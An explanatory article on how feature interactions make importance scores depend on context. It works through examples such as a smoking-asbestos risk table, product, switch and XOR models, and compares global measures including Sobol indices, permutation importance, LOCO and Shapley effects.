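# Context-dependent feature importance: how interactions change which variables matter, and why global rankings can mislead

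## What are feature importance and interaction?

Feature importance is a number that expresses how much one input variable, or feature, matters to a predictive model. After fitting a model, analysts often look first at a list of its features ranked by importance. They want this list because many models that predict well, such as neural networks or random forests (which average the output of many decision trees), have no short set of coefficients to read.

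Feature importance rankings can change with the method used to compute them. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a random forest that predicts daily bike rentals from 12 features over 731 days. Two standard methods both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since data collection began among the top six features, but in different orders. Methods can disagree because they measure different things. According to *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026), they can also disagree because they differ in how they treat correlated features and interactions.

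Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Smoking adds far more to the risk of lung cancer in people who have breathed asbestos than in people who have not, so no single figure for the importance of smoking fits both groups.

### Three quantities under one name

A model is a function that takes the feature values of one case, such as a person or an apartment, and returns a prediction, such as a price or a probability. It can be written as f(x1, x2, ...), where x1 is the value of feature 1. People use "importance" for at least three quantities computed from such a function.

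A feature's importance can mean how much the model's prediction changes when that feature is altered and the others are held fixed. It can also mean how much the model's error, measured against the true outcomes, grows when the feature's values are corrupted. If the analyst corrupts them by shuffling them across cases, the result is called permutation importance. A third meaning is the feature's share of a prediction. For example, if a model predicts a price of 300 for one apartment and 200 on average, the SHAP method divides the difference of 100 among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.

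Only the change in error requires knowing the true outcomes. For that reason, Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, reserve the word "importance" for it and speak of "feature effects" when a method uses only predictions. They note that other writers use "importance" more loosely. This looser usage is common and does some harm, because the quantities can differ completely for the same feature.

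Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) showed in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that two measures of feature importance can disagree. They generated 20 features and a target as independent random noise and fitted a boosted-tree model to a small sample. The model overfitted, picking up accidental patterns in the training data. Average SHAP values were clearly above zero for the features the model relied on, while permutation importance on fresh test data was about zero for all 20. Both results are right, because the model does use those features even though they are useless for prediction.

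Importance can also be local, with one score per feature for a single case, or global, with one score per feature for a whole dataset or population. Many global scores are averages of local ones. For example, Casalicchio and colleagues compute how much the error on each case changes when one feature takes other values, and the mean of these changes over all cases is an estimate of permutation importance. Such an average can describe every case well or almost none, depending largely on interactions.

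### When effects add and when they interact

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, introduce the subject with a small table of lung cancer risks. In cases per 10,000 people it looks like this:

| | No asbestos exposure | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 11 | 67 |
| Smoker | 95 | 450 |

Treat the table as a model with two features. You supply a person's smoking status and asbestos exposure, and it returns a risk.

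A model is additive if it has the form f(x1, x2) = c + g1(x1) + g2(x2), a constant plus one separate contribution per feature. Changing feature 1 from a' to a then moves the prediction by g1(a) − g1(a'), whatever the value of feature 2. The rates in the table are not additive, because smoking adds 95 − 11 = 84 cases per 10,000 without asbestos exposure and 450 − 67 = 383 with it.

The gap between those two effects is the second difference:

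f(a, b) − f(a', b) − f(a, b') + f(a', b')

Here a and a' are two values of feature 1, and b and b' are two values of feature 2. In an additive model the terms cancel and the result is zero. In the table it is 450 − 67 − 95 + 11 = 299. Interaction is a property of the pair, so it does not matter which feature comes first. Asbestos adds 56 for non-smokers and 355 for smokers, and 355 − 56 is again 299. With more than two features, a feature has no interactions if the model splits into a function of that feature alone plus a function of all the others.

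It is often useful to separate what a feature does on average from what it does only in company. The standard tool is the functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance), which writes any two-feature function as

f(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2).

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute the terms for any number of features, starting with the constant. With two features, the constant f0 is the average prediction. The main effect f1(x1) is the average prediction with feature 1 held at x1, minus f0, and f2(x2) is computed the same way for feature 2. The interaction term f12(x1, x2) is the model's prediction minus f0 and both main effects.

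To apply it to the table, suppose half of all people smoke, half are exposed to asbestos, and the two are independent. The average risk is then 155.75. Smokers average 272.5, so the main effect of smoking is +116.75 for smokers and −116.75 for non-smokers. The same arithmetic gives a main effect of ±102.75 for asbestos.

| Case | Constant | Smoking | Asbestos | Interaction | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
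| Neither | 155.75 | −116.75 | −102.75 | +74.75 | 11 |
| Asbestos only | 155.75 | −116.75 | +102.75 | −74.75 | 67 |
| Smoking only | 155.75 | +116.75 | −102.75 | −74.75 | 95 |
| Both | 155.75 | +116.75 | +102.75 | +74.75 | 450 |

The interaction term appears in every row, not just the one for people with both exposures, and its size is a quarter of the second difference. It corrects for the fact that each main effect is an average over people with and without the other exposure. The main effect of smoking, for example, overstates what smoking does to someone who has never breathed asbestos and understates it for someone who has.

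Each main effect averages to zero, and the interaction term averages to zero within every row and column of the two-by-two table. According to *SAILS* (2026), conditions like these make the split unique when the features are independent; correlated features require a modified, weighted version. When the features are independent, the variances of the terms also add up to the variance of the predictions. For the lung cancer table, the main effect of smoking accounts for 46 percent of the variance, that of asbestos for 35 percent and the interaction for 19 percent. Two features give four terms, but ten give 1,024, one for every subset, which is too many for a readable explanation.

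### Profiles, averages and replacement values

A ceteris-paribus profile (Latin for "other things equal"), also called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, shows the same ideas graphically. It plots the predictions for one case as a single feature varies across its range and the other features stay at that case's values. For a person without asbestos exposure, the profile for smoking runs from 11 to 95.

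A profile from a real model is less regular. The textbook chapter *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* uses a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic. For Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class, the predicted probability of survival is 0.246. If only his class changes, the prediction becomes 0.054 for second class, 0.100 for third, and 0.454 for the deck crew.

Partial dependence is the average of the ceteris-paribus profiles over all cases. With half the population in each asbestos group, the partial dependence for smoking runs from 39 (the mean of 11 and 67) to 272.5 (the mean of 95 and 450). The interaction term averages out, so these values are the constant plus the main effect. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* shows that the partial dependence curve consists of exactly those two terms.

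The individual profiles show whether the loss matters. If a feature has no interactions, its profiles all have the same shape and differ only in height, so their average has that shape too. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, checked this on simulated data in which the outcome was x1² + x2 plus noise. They fitted a model that could include an interaction between x1 and x2. The profiles for x1 were near-identical parabolas at different heights, so the model had found almost no interaction. They could not have learned this from the average curve alone, because it doesn't show whether the individual profiles have the same shape.

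The age profiles in the Titanic forest are not parallel. *Partial-dependence Profiles*, a chapter of the same textbook, averages them separately for women and men and finds that predicted survival changes less with age for women than for men. The overall average combines the two patterns.

Any average of this kind also depends on who is in it. Suppose that only one person in ten has asbestos exposure. Partial dependence for smoking now runs from 16.6 to 130.5, a rise of about 114, compared with 233.5 before. Smoking's average effect has roughly halved, although the risk table is unchanged, because the reference distribution is different. This distribution supplies replacement values for the features whose own values the analyst sets aside. Some methods use a single baseline case instead. With an unexposed person as the baseline, the effect of smoking is 84.

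When features are correlated, the analyst must also choose between a marginal and a conditional reference distribution. The marginal distribution doesn't depend on the features that keep their values, so it can pair a tiny apartment with ten rooms. If the distribution is conditioned on those features, it yields only room counts that occur in tiny apartments.

Herbinger and colleagues give an example in which marginal and conditional replacement produce different average predictions. Their model is 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4. The feature x3 is −1 or 1 with equal probability, x4 varies around x3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the product term averages to zero. When x4 is set to 1, marginal replacement gives an average prediction of 2, which is the model's term for x4. Conditional replacement gives 2.76, because x3 is more often 1 than −1 when x4 is high, and here it averages 0.76. The additional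 0.76 enters the model through x3, but a conditional method attributes it to x4. Molnar and colleagues therefore recommend marginal methods for learning about a model's mechanism and conditional ones for learning about associations in the data. They warn that marginal methods may evaluate the model on inputs for which there was little or no training data.

### The same model on another scale

Whether two features interact also depends on the units of the output. This affects almost every model that predicts a probability.

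A logistic model adds up its contributions as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then converts the sum into a probability p. Suppose one feature has a coefficient of 2 and there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. Raising the feature by one unit always adds 2 to the log-odds. This raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 for a case that starts at log-odds 0, but only from 0.02 to 0.12 for a case that starts at −4. The other features set the starting point, so they determine how much this feature can change the probability. *Non-significant p-values?* makes the same point about such models in general, that the conversion introduces an interaction whether or not the analyst specified one.

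Importance scores also depend on the scale of the model's output. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021), a feature's Shapley value on the log-odds scale depends only on that feature's value, but for the same model and case, its Shapley value on the probability scale depends on the values of all the features.

Interactions also depend on scale outside logistic models. The lung cancer risks have a positive second difference, but their interaction is negative on the ratio scale. Relative to people with neither exposure, smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6, asbestos alone by 6.1, and the two together by 40.9, which is less than 8.6 × 6.1 ≈ 52.5. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on the additive scale, the ratio scale or both. A statement that two features interact therefore conveys very little without a scale.

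Which scale to use depends on the goal. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 0.02 to 0.05 in people with one genotype and from 0.04 to 0.09 in those with another. The ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25). But 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second, so a clinic with 100 doses should compare differences.

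Some interactions remain under any rescaling of the outcome that keeps larger values larger. For example, consider an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise (the "exclusive or", or XOR). Changing the first feature from 0 to 1 raises the outcome if the second is 0 and lowers it if the second is 1. Such a rescaling can't make these two effects equal, because one is still an increase and the other a decrease. Epidemiologists call this a crossover interaction because the effect changes direction, and it is the kind of interaction that makes a single score per feature hardest to defend.

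### A fitted model is not the world

All the quantities so far describe a function, but people usually care about the process that produced the data and hope the function resembles it. *Feature Importance* (2023) distinguishes importance in the underlying population from importance to a given estimator, and distinguishes both from causal importance, which concerns what would happen if someone intervened.

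A feature can have a high importance score because the model relies on it, even if it is unrelated to the target in the population. Ewald and colleagues construct a target y that is pure noise, a feature x1 unrelated to y, and a feature x2 that is a copy of x1. Their model predicts x1 − x2, which is always zero before shuffling, and its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x1 breaks the match between the two features and raises the error to 3. The permutation importance of x1 is the increase in error, which is 2.

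Even with a perfect model, importance in the population can be defined in more than one way. In the XOR example, one feature alone doesn't help predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. Ewald and colleagues therefore distinguish a feature's association with the target on its own from its association once the other features are known. A doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is related to a disease at all, or whether it is still worth measuring when the other test results are available. If the model fits badly, its importance scores are a poor guide to both. Molnar and colleagues advise checking the model's performance on unseen data before using an explanation to draw conclusions about the world.

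Causal claims need further justification. The chapter on *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* describes a model that predicts the survival of lung cancer patients from their treatment and other variables. Changing the treatment in the input shows how the prediction would change. It doesn't necessarily show how long the patient would live under the other treatment, because doctors may have chosen treatments according to how ill patients were, and the model has learned from the resulting data. Similarly, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that an interaction, whose presence already depends on the scale, may not have a meaningful causal interpretation.

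## How can a variable matter in one case and not in another?

A simple model with this behaviour multiplies two features: f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, where both features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Swapping the features leaves the formula unchanged, so they are equally important over the whole population. In their textbook chapter *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, Biecek and Burzykowski look at the case where x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and the prediction is 0. Changing x1 to a new value z changes the prediction to z·1 = z, which can be as high as 1. Changing x2 instead leaves the prediction at 0·z = 0, so only x1 matters at this point. Their score for a feature, the average distance between the original prediction and the predictions obtained by varying that feature, is 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2.

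Other cases give other answers:

| Case (x1, x2) | Prediction | Profile of x1 | Profile of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | z | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | z |
| (1, 1) | 1 | z | z |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | z/2 | z/2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each profile is a straight line whose slope is the value of the *other* feature, because the derivative of x1·x2 is x2 with respect to x1 and x1 with respect to x2. Sales in an online shop are also a product, the number of visitors times the share who buy, so persuading a larger share to buy doesn't change sales if nobody visits.

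At (0, 0) both profiles are flat. Each profile changes only one feature, so neither shows that raising both features to 1 would raise the prediction from 0 to 1.

Cases as lopsided as (0, 1) are rare, but milder imbalances are common. The slope for x2 is more than twice the slope for x1 when x1 > 2·x2, which happens in a quarter of all cases, and the reverse happens in another quarter. So a ranking that puts the two features level is correct for the population, but in half of the individual cases one feature's slope is more than twice the other's.

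*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) separates what a feature does on average from what it does in a given case. The standalone effect is the average change in the prediction when one feature takes the case's value and all the others come from the reference distribution. The in-context effect is the prediction for the case minus the average prediction when only that feature is replaced. For the case (0, 1), setting x2 to 1 raises the average prediction from 0.25 to 0.5, so the standalone effect of x2 is 0.25. Its in-context effect is 0, because the prediction for the case is 0 and the average prediction when x2 is replaced is also 0.

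### Switches

In the product model, a feature loses its influence gradually as the other one approaches zero, but in a switch model it can lose all of it at once. Let f = x1 when x3 is positive and f = x2 otherwise, with all three features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. For the case (0.8, −0.6, 0.5), x3 is positive, so the prediction is 0.8. The profile of x1 is z, and the profile of x2 is flat at 0.8. If x3 changes to −0.5, the profile of x1 becomes flat at −0.6 and the profile of x2 becomes z. x1 and x2 are each irrelevant in half of all cases.

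The profile of x3 is a step, with a value of −0.6 up to zero and 0.8 above zero. The jump is x1 − x2 = 1.4, so how much x3 matters depends on how far apart x1 and x2 are, and if they are equal it doesn't matter at all. A measure based on slopes would always give x3 no importance, because the slope of its profile is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist.

Some variables determine which others are informative. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call these "control flow features" and expect them in many real datasets. In their example of predicting death among patients with chest pain, the control flow feature is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, cardiac imaging is the informative test; if it is normal, the pain may not come from the heart and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Ellinson, Afshar and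 Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, describe a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is above 20°C.

Switches are also a standard test for explanation methods, because the experimenter knows which features the formula uses in each case. One test by Ellinson and colleagues has 11 independent, normally distributed features. If x11 is negative, the probability of the outcome depends on x1·x2. Otherwise it depends on x3² + x4² + x5² + x6² − 4.

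The designer of such a test has to decide whether the switch itself counts as important. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) counts it as relevant in every case because it determines which rule applies. Jethani and colleagues do too, which fits their definition of the task as finding the smallest set of features that predicts the outcome as well as all the features together. For (0.8, −0.6, 0.5) in the switch model, that set is x1 and x3, because those two values determine the prediction whatever x2 is.

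But for (0.8, 0.8, 0.5), x1 and x2 are also enough, because both branches return 0.8. If x1 is 0.80 and x2 is 0.79, the smallest set includes the switch, even though flipping it changes the prediction by only 0.01. So a feature can be necessary for calculating a prediction exactly and still have almost no effect on it.

Some methods omit the switch even when its effect is large. Jethani and colleagues studied methods that train two models together: a selector, which picks a few features for each case, and a predictor, which predicts the outcome from those features alone. They proved that when each extra feature is penalized, the preferred solution leaves out control flow features, such as the switch. In the switch model, the selector can give the predictor only x1 when x3 is positive and only x2 otherwise. The predictor can then infer the sign of x3 from which feature it receives, so leaving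 out x3 doesn't reduce accuracy.

The irrelevance of the unused branch is an example of context-specific independence, a term from research on probabilistic models. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, first presented in 1996, study independence that holds only for certain values of certain variables. *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011) defines a context as an assignment of one value to each variable in some chosen set, which need not include all the other features. In the switch model, a positive value of x3 is enough to make the output independent of x2.

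### Unmet conditions and spare ones

Suppose one bank approves a loan only if the applicant has both a steady income and a clean credit record (an AND rule), while another approves anyone who has a steady income or a guarantor (an OR rule). Each feature is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and approval is 1. The table shows which features could change the decision if changed alone, for these two rules and for the exclusive-or (XOR) rule from the previous section.

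| Case (x1, x2) | AND: output | AND: features that matter | OR: output | OR: features that matter | XOR: output | XOR: features that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | none | 0 | x1 and x2 | 0 | x1 and x2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | x2 | 1 | x1 | 1 | x1 and x2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | x1 | 1 | x2 | 1 | x1 and x2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | x1 and x2 | 1 | none | 0 | x1 and x2 |

The AND rule is the product model restricted to the values 0 and 1. At (1, 0) the applicant has an income but a poor credit record, and because the credit condition is unmet, the income has no effect on the result. *Local MDI+* (2025) uses similar terms in its simulations, each equal to 1 only when two features are both above zero. It describes models containing such terms as common in genomics.

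An applicant at (1, 1) has both an income and a guarantor. Under the OR rule, neither feature matters on its own, because losing just one would not change the approval, but losing both would.

Income can get identical scores in two very different situations: when a bad credit record stops it from helping, and when a guarantor makes it unnecessary. Suppose each feature is 1 for half the population, independently of the other. In the AND case (1, 0), income has a standalone effect of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and an in-context effect of 0. In the OR case (1, 1), its standalone effect is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and its in-context effect is again 0.

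Oh calls the income "redundant" in the OR case and "gated" in the AND case, and distinguishes the two by the effect of the remaining features. In the OR case, the guarantor alone raises the rule's average output from 0.75 to 1, so it supplies what the income would have supplied. In the AND case, the poor credit record lowers the average output from 0.25 to 0.

If both conditions of the AND rule hold, the income has an in-context effect of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, twice its standalone effect. Oh calls this "amplified" and finds an example in a random forest fitted to medical insurance charges. For smokers, the standalone effect of smoking was about $18,800. Among seven smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, the in-context effect was on average about $7,200 higher, or roughly $26,000. Among smokers with a lower index, it was about $8,800 lower, or roughly $10,000. These figures are differences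 between predictions, not estimates of what smoking costs.

### When the direction reverses

Context can change the sign of a feature's effect as well as its size. Suppose f = x2·sign(x1), with both features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. When x2 is set to z, its profile is z if x1 is positive and −z if x1 is negative, so increasing x2 raises f in the first case and lowers it in the second. Similarly, a rising share price is a gain for an investor who owns the share and a loss for one who has bet against it.

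Half the profiles of x2 rise and half fall at the same rate, so the partial dependence of x2 is flat at zero. The partial dependence of x1 is also flat, because each profile of x1 jumps by 2·x2 as x1 goes from negative to positive, which is a rise for half the population and a fall for the other half. Both main effects are zero, so the interaction accounts for all of the variance.

Opposite effects don't always cancel out on average. One of Oh's test functions is 2·x1 − 3·x1·x2, where the slope for x1 is 2 − 3·x2. If x2 is uniform between 0 and 1, the slope averages 0.5, so the partial dependence curve for x1 rises. But the curve has the wrong direction for the third of cases with x2 above two thirds, where raising x1 lowers the prediction.

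Exclusive-or is the two-valued version of a full reversal. As the table above shows, changing either feature always changes the output, so by that test both features matter as much as possible in every case. Yet neither feature alone helps predict the output.

### Measuring context-dependence in bits

We can define context-dependence for data instead of a formula by measuring how much a feature reveals about the output. Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome and equals −Σ p·log2(p), where p runs over the probabilities of the possible values. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely values has 2 bits. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about the output Y. In the exclusive-or example, x1 alone provides 0 bits of information about the output, but it provides 1 bit once x2 is known.

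Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2016), in *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests*, base their definition on such changes. A feature Xm is context-dependent with respect to a context variable Xc if there is some set B of other features, possibly empty, with values b, and some value xc, such that

I(Y; Xm | B = b, Xc = xc) ≠ I(Y; Xm | B = b).

A feature is context-dependent if, in at least one situation, learning the context changes how informative the feature is. Otherwise, it is context-independent.

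Their first example has three features, X1, X2 and Xc, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the others. The output has four possible values:

| X2 | Xc | Output Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | equal to X1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 or 3, by a coin flip |
| 1 | 0 | 2 or 3, by a coin flip |
| 1 | 1 | equal to X1 |

If you know that X2 is 0 but don't know Xc, all four outputs are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. If you then learn that X1 is 0, the output is 0 with probability one half, and 2 or 3 with probability one quarter each. The uncertainty is now 1.5 bits, so X1 has supplied 0.5 bits. If you also know from the start that Xc is 0, the output must equal X1, so learning X1 supplies a full bit. Knowing that Xc is 0 doubles the information X1 supplies, so X1 is context-dependent.

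When X2 is 1, learning that Xc is 0 has the opposite effect, because the output is then equally likely to be 2 or 3 and X1 gives no information about which. Averaged over the two values of X2, X1 supplies 0.5 bits whether Xc is 0, 1 or unknown, so an analyst who split the data by Xc and compared the averages would find no difference. The definition therefore requires a change for some particular values b, rather than on average.

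The relation is also asymmetric. The importance of X1 depends on the context Xc, but the importance of Xc doesn't depend on X1. If you know X2, you can determine Xc from the output, since outputs of 0 and 1 occur only when Xc equals X2. Xc therefore provides 1 bit of information about the output, whether or not you know X1. If you don't know X2, Xc provides 0 bits in both cases. The second difference, by contrast, is the same whichever feature comes first.

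Sutera and colleagues call a context-dependent feature context-complementary, for a given context value, if learning that value never reduces the feature's information about the output, whatever else is known. They call it context-redundant if learning the value never increases that information. For example, suppose the output Y equals X1 when the context Xc is 1 and X2 when Xc is 0, and that X1, X2 and Xc are independent fair coin flips. If Xc is unknown, X1 matches Y three times out of four and supplies about 0.19 bits. X1 supplies 1 bit when Xc is 1, where it is context-complementary, and nothing when Xc is 0, where it is context-redundant.

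Comparing averages does work here, because 1 bit and 0 bits average to 0.5, not 0.19. In the four-valued example, X1 fits neither label, because learning Xc raises X1's information for one value of X2 and lowers it for the other.

A feature can become context-dependent without any change in its own behaviour. Sutera and colleagues considered the task of predicting a digit from the seven segments of a digital display. In one context, all the segments worked normally. In the other, three of them were unrelated to the digit. Those three segments were context-dependent, but so were the other four, because they add more to a prediction when the broken segments add nothing.

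### Turney's earlier definition

Turney (1996), in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, sorted features into three kinds. A primary feature helps predict the class by itself, a contextual feature helps only in combination with others, and an irrelevant feature never helps. For recognising spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant.

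Turney calls a feature weakly context-sensitive to another if, in some situation, each changes the probability of the class when the other is already known. This relation is symmetric. Strong context-sensitivity also requires the first feature to be primary and the second to be contextual, so it is asymmetric.

Turney illustrates this with a table of probabilities for a class Y that is 0 or 1. The probabilities that Y is 1 work out as follows:

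| | X2 = 0 | X2 = 1 | X2 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| X1 = 1 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

X1 is primary because it shifts the probability that Y is 1 even when X2 is unknown. X2 is contextual because knowing it alone leaves that probability at 0.5. If you know only that X1 is 1, the better guess is that Y is 0, but learning that X2 is also 1 changes the better guess to 1. The effect of X1 also reverses direction here. Changing X1 from 0 to 1 lowers the probability by 0.40 when X2 is 0 and raises it by about 0.07 when X2 is 1.

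Sutera and colleagues object to two parts of Turney's definition. It requires one feature to be informative alone and the other not, which they find unnatural. It also doesn't count an exact copy of the context variable as context-sensitive, which they find counter-intuitive. They see such a copy as clearly dependent on context, because it may be very informative when the context is unknown but adds nothing once the context is known.

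Four small models show where the definitions differ and how they compare with interaction. All features are coin flips, and they are independent except in the last row.

| Model | Effect of changing X1 depends on Xc | Context-dependent | Weakly context-sensitive | Strongly context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X1 if Xc = 1, otherwise X2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Y = exclusive-or of X1 and Xc | yes | yes | yes | no |
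| Y = X1 + Xc | no | yes | yes | no |
| Y = Xc, and X1 is a copy of Xc | no | yes | no | no |

The sum row shows that a feature can be context-dependent in the information sense even when its effect is the same in every case. Because the sum is additive, raising X1 from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the output. But X1 supplies 0.5 bits when Xc is unknown and 1 bit when it is known, because without Xc, some totals could come from either value of X1. Strong context-sensitivity excludes the sum, but it also excludes exclusive-or, where neither feature is primary and the interaction is as strong as possible.

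Turney, in *The Management of Context-Sensitive Features*, gives an example of the same blurring, in which a doctor uses an oral thermometer to tell sick people from healthy ones. Some patients have just woken up and others have just exercised, which also raises body temperature. The reading separates the sick from the healthy fairly well within either group, but less well when the groups are mixed. If exercise simply adds the same amount to everyone's temperature, the doctor can subtract that amount and use a single threshold for all. A subtraction like this would not work for the investor who has bet against a share, because a rise in the price then means a loss.

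## What do global importance scores do with interactions?

A global importance score gives each feature one number, but an interaction involves two or more features. A method can leave the interaction out, count it in full for each of those features, or divide it among them, and this choice can change the ranking. In the switch model, where x3 determines whether the prediction equals x1 or x2, some scores rank x3 last, others rank it level with x1 and x2, and one common score can rank it first.

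The calculations below assume independent features and a model that predicts as well as possible, so any disagreement comes from the scores themselves. Correlated features complicate all of the scores and are discussed last.

### Shares of the variance

Sobol indices come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a system's inputs produces uncertainty in its output. They build on the functional ANOVA decomposition, in which the variances of the main effects and interaction terms add up to the variance of the predictions. The first-order index of feature j is

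S_j = Var(E[f | X_j]) / Var(f).

The index averages the predictions at each value of feature j, then divides the variance of those averages by the variance of all predictions. The averages form the partial dependence curve, so the index is the main effect's share of the variance. According to *Enhancing Variable Importance in Random Forests* (2024), it is also the expected reduction in variance from fixing the feature at one value.

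The total index works the other way round. Fix every feature except j, measure how much the prediction still varies, and average that over all cases:

T_j = E[Var(f | X_−j)] / Var(f),

where X_−j stands for all features other than j. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) credits this index to Homma and Saltelli (1996), who wanted a score that captures a feature's main effect together with every interaction it takes part in.

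The product model f = x1·x2, with both features uniform between 0 and 1, has an average prediction of 1/4 and a variance of 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. With x1 fixed, the average prediction is x1/2, so the main effect of x1 is x1/2 − 1/4, which has a variance of 3/144. The main effect of x2 has the same variance. Subtracting the constant and both main effects from x1·x2 leaves the interaction term (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2), with a variance of 1/144.

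Each feature therefore has a first-order index of 3/7, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 1/7. Each feature's total index is 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7. The first-order indices sum to 6/7 because they omit the interaction, and the total indices sum to 8/7 because they include it twice. The sum of the total indices would include an interaction among three features three times.

If the formula stays x1·x2 but both features range from −1 to 1, the average prediction with x1 fixed is x1 times the average of x2, which is zero. The same holds with x2 fixed, so both main effects vanish and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. The first-order indices fall to 0 and the total indices rise to 1. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would conclude that neither feature matters, even though the two together fully determine the model's output.

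If both features have mean μ and variance σ², each main effect has variance μ²σ² and the interaction has variance σ⁴. Each feature's first-order index is then μ²/(2μ² + σ²), which depends on how far the mean is from zero relative to the features' spread. The indices changed here because the formula was applied to a different population, not because the units changed. Subtracting a constant from a feature and rewriting the formula to compensate would leave every prediction, and so every index, unchanged.

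### Shuffling a feature or leaving it out

Permutation importance, the rise in error after shuffling a feature, has the formula

PI_j = E[L(Y, f(X̃_j, X_−j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where L is a measure of error, Y is the true outcome and X̃_j is a value of feature j taken from a random case. In practice, analysts repeat the shuffle several times on test data and average the results, which makes the estimate more stable.

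Shuffling a feature also breaks its interactions with other features, even though the formula contains no interaction term. Each feature's score therefore includes all of its interactions in full, as Casalicchio and colleagues point out. If L is the squared error, we can calculate exactly how much the interactions contribute.

Suppose that the outcome is f(X) plus noise that averages to zero. Before the shuffle, the model's error is just the variance of the noise. The shuffle adds the average squared difference between the original prediction and the new one. Because all the other features keep their values, these two predictions are independent draws from the same distribution, and the expected squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. So

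PI_j = 2·E[Var(f | X_−j)] = 2·T_j·Var(f).

In the product model on [0,1], this gives 2 × 4/7 × 7/144 = 1/18 for each feature. A direct calculation gives the same value. Replacing x1 with a random value x1' changes the prediction by (x1' − x1)·x2, and the mean squared change is 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18.

The factor of two depends on the software. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, studied three versions of permutation importance in popular random forest packages. With independent features, two of them, including the one in the Python library scikit-learn, approach twice the total variance as the amount of data grows. The third, an option in the R package randomForestSRC, approaches the total variance. It shuffles the feature separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before computing the error. Averaging over many shuffled values gives the mean prediction,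 and the expected squared distance from a draw to its mean is one variance, not two. Independent features rank the same either way, but their raw scores can differ by a factor of two between packages.

Permutation importance also depends on the error measure. Ewald and colleagues consider a perfect model of the exclusive-or of two coin flips and measure its error by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Shuffling one flip makes the model give the correct answer a probability of zero in half of all cases, so that flip's permutation importance is infinite. With squared error it would be 1/2.

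Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) removes the feature from the data and trains a new model on the rest:

LOCO_j = E[L(Y, f_−j(X_−j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where f_−j is the new model. In the product model, the best prediction without x1 is x2/2, and the squared error rises by 1/36. That is the total index times the variance, 4/7 × 7/144, or half the permutation importance. With squared error, independent features and ideal models, LOCO and permutation importance therefore rank features identically.

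The opposite procedure, leave-one-covariate-in, compares a model that uses only feature j with one that predicts the same value for every observation. In the product model, using x1 alone reduces the squared error by 1/48, the first-order index times the variance. This reduction excludes the interaction because a model with only one feature cannot represent it.

### Dividing the interaction equally

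In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) propose considering every subset of features. They object to methods that remove one feature from the full set, because when two features carry the same information, removing either does no harm and both look unimportant. They also object to methods that examine one feature alone, because features that are useful only together then look unimportant.

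The Shapley effect does this for variance. Let v(S) = Var(E[f | X_S]) be the variance explained by a set of features S. Add the features one at a time, note how much v rises when feature j joins, and average that rise over all possible orders. With d features, this amounts to

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!]·[v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. In the product model, x1 adds 3/144 if it comes first and 7/144 − 3/144 = 4/144 if it comes second. The average is 3.5/144, exactly half of the total variance. The interaction of 1/144 appears only once both features are present, so whichever comes second receives it, and averaging over the two orders splits it equally. When features are independent, an interaction among three features gives a third of its variance to each. The shares always sum to 1.

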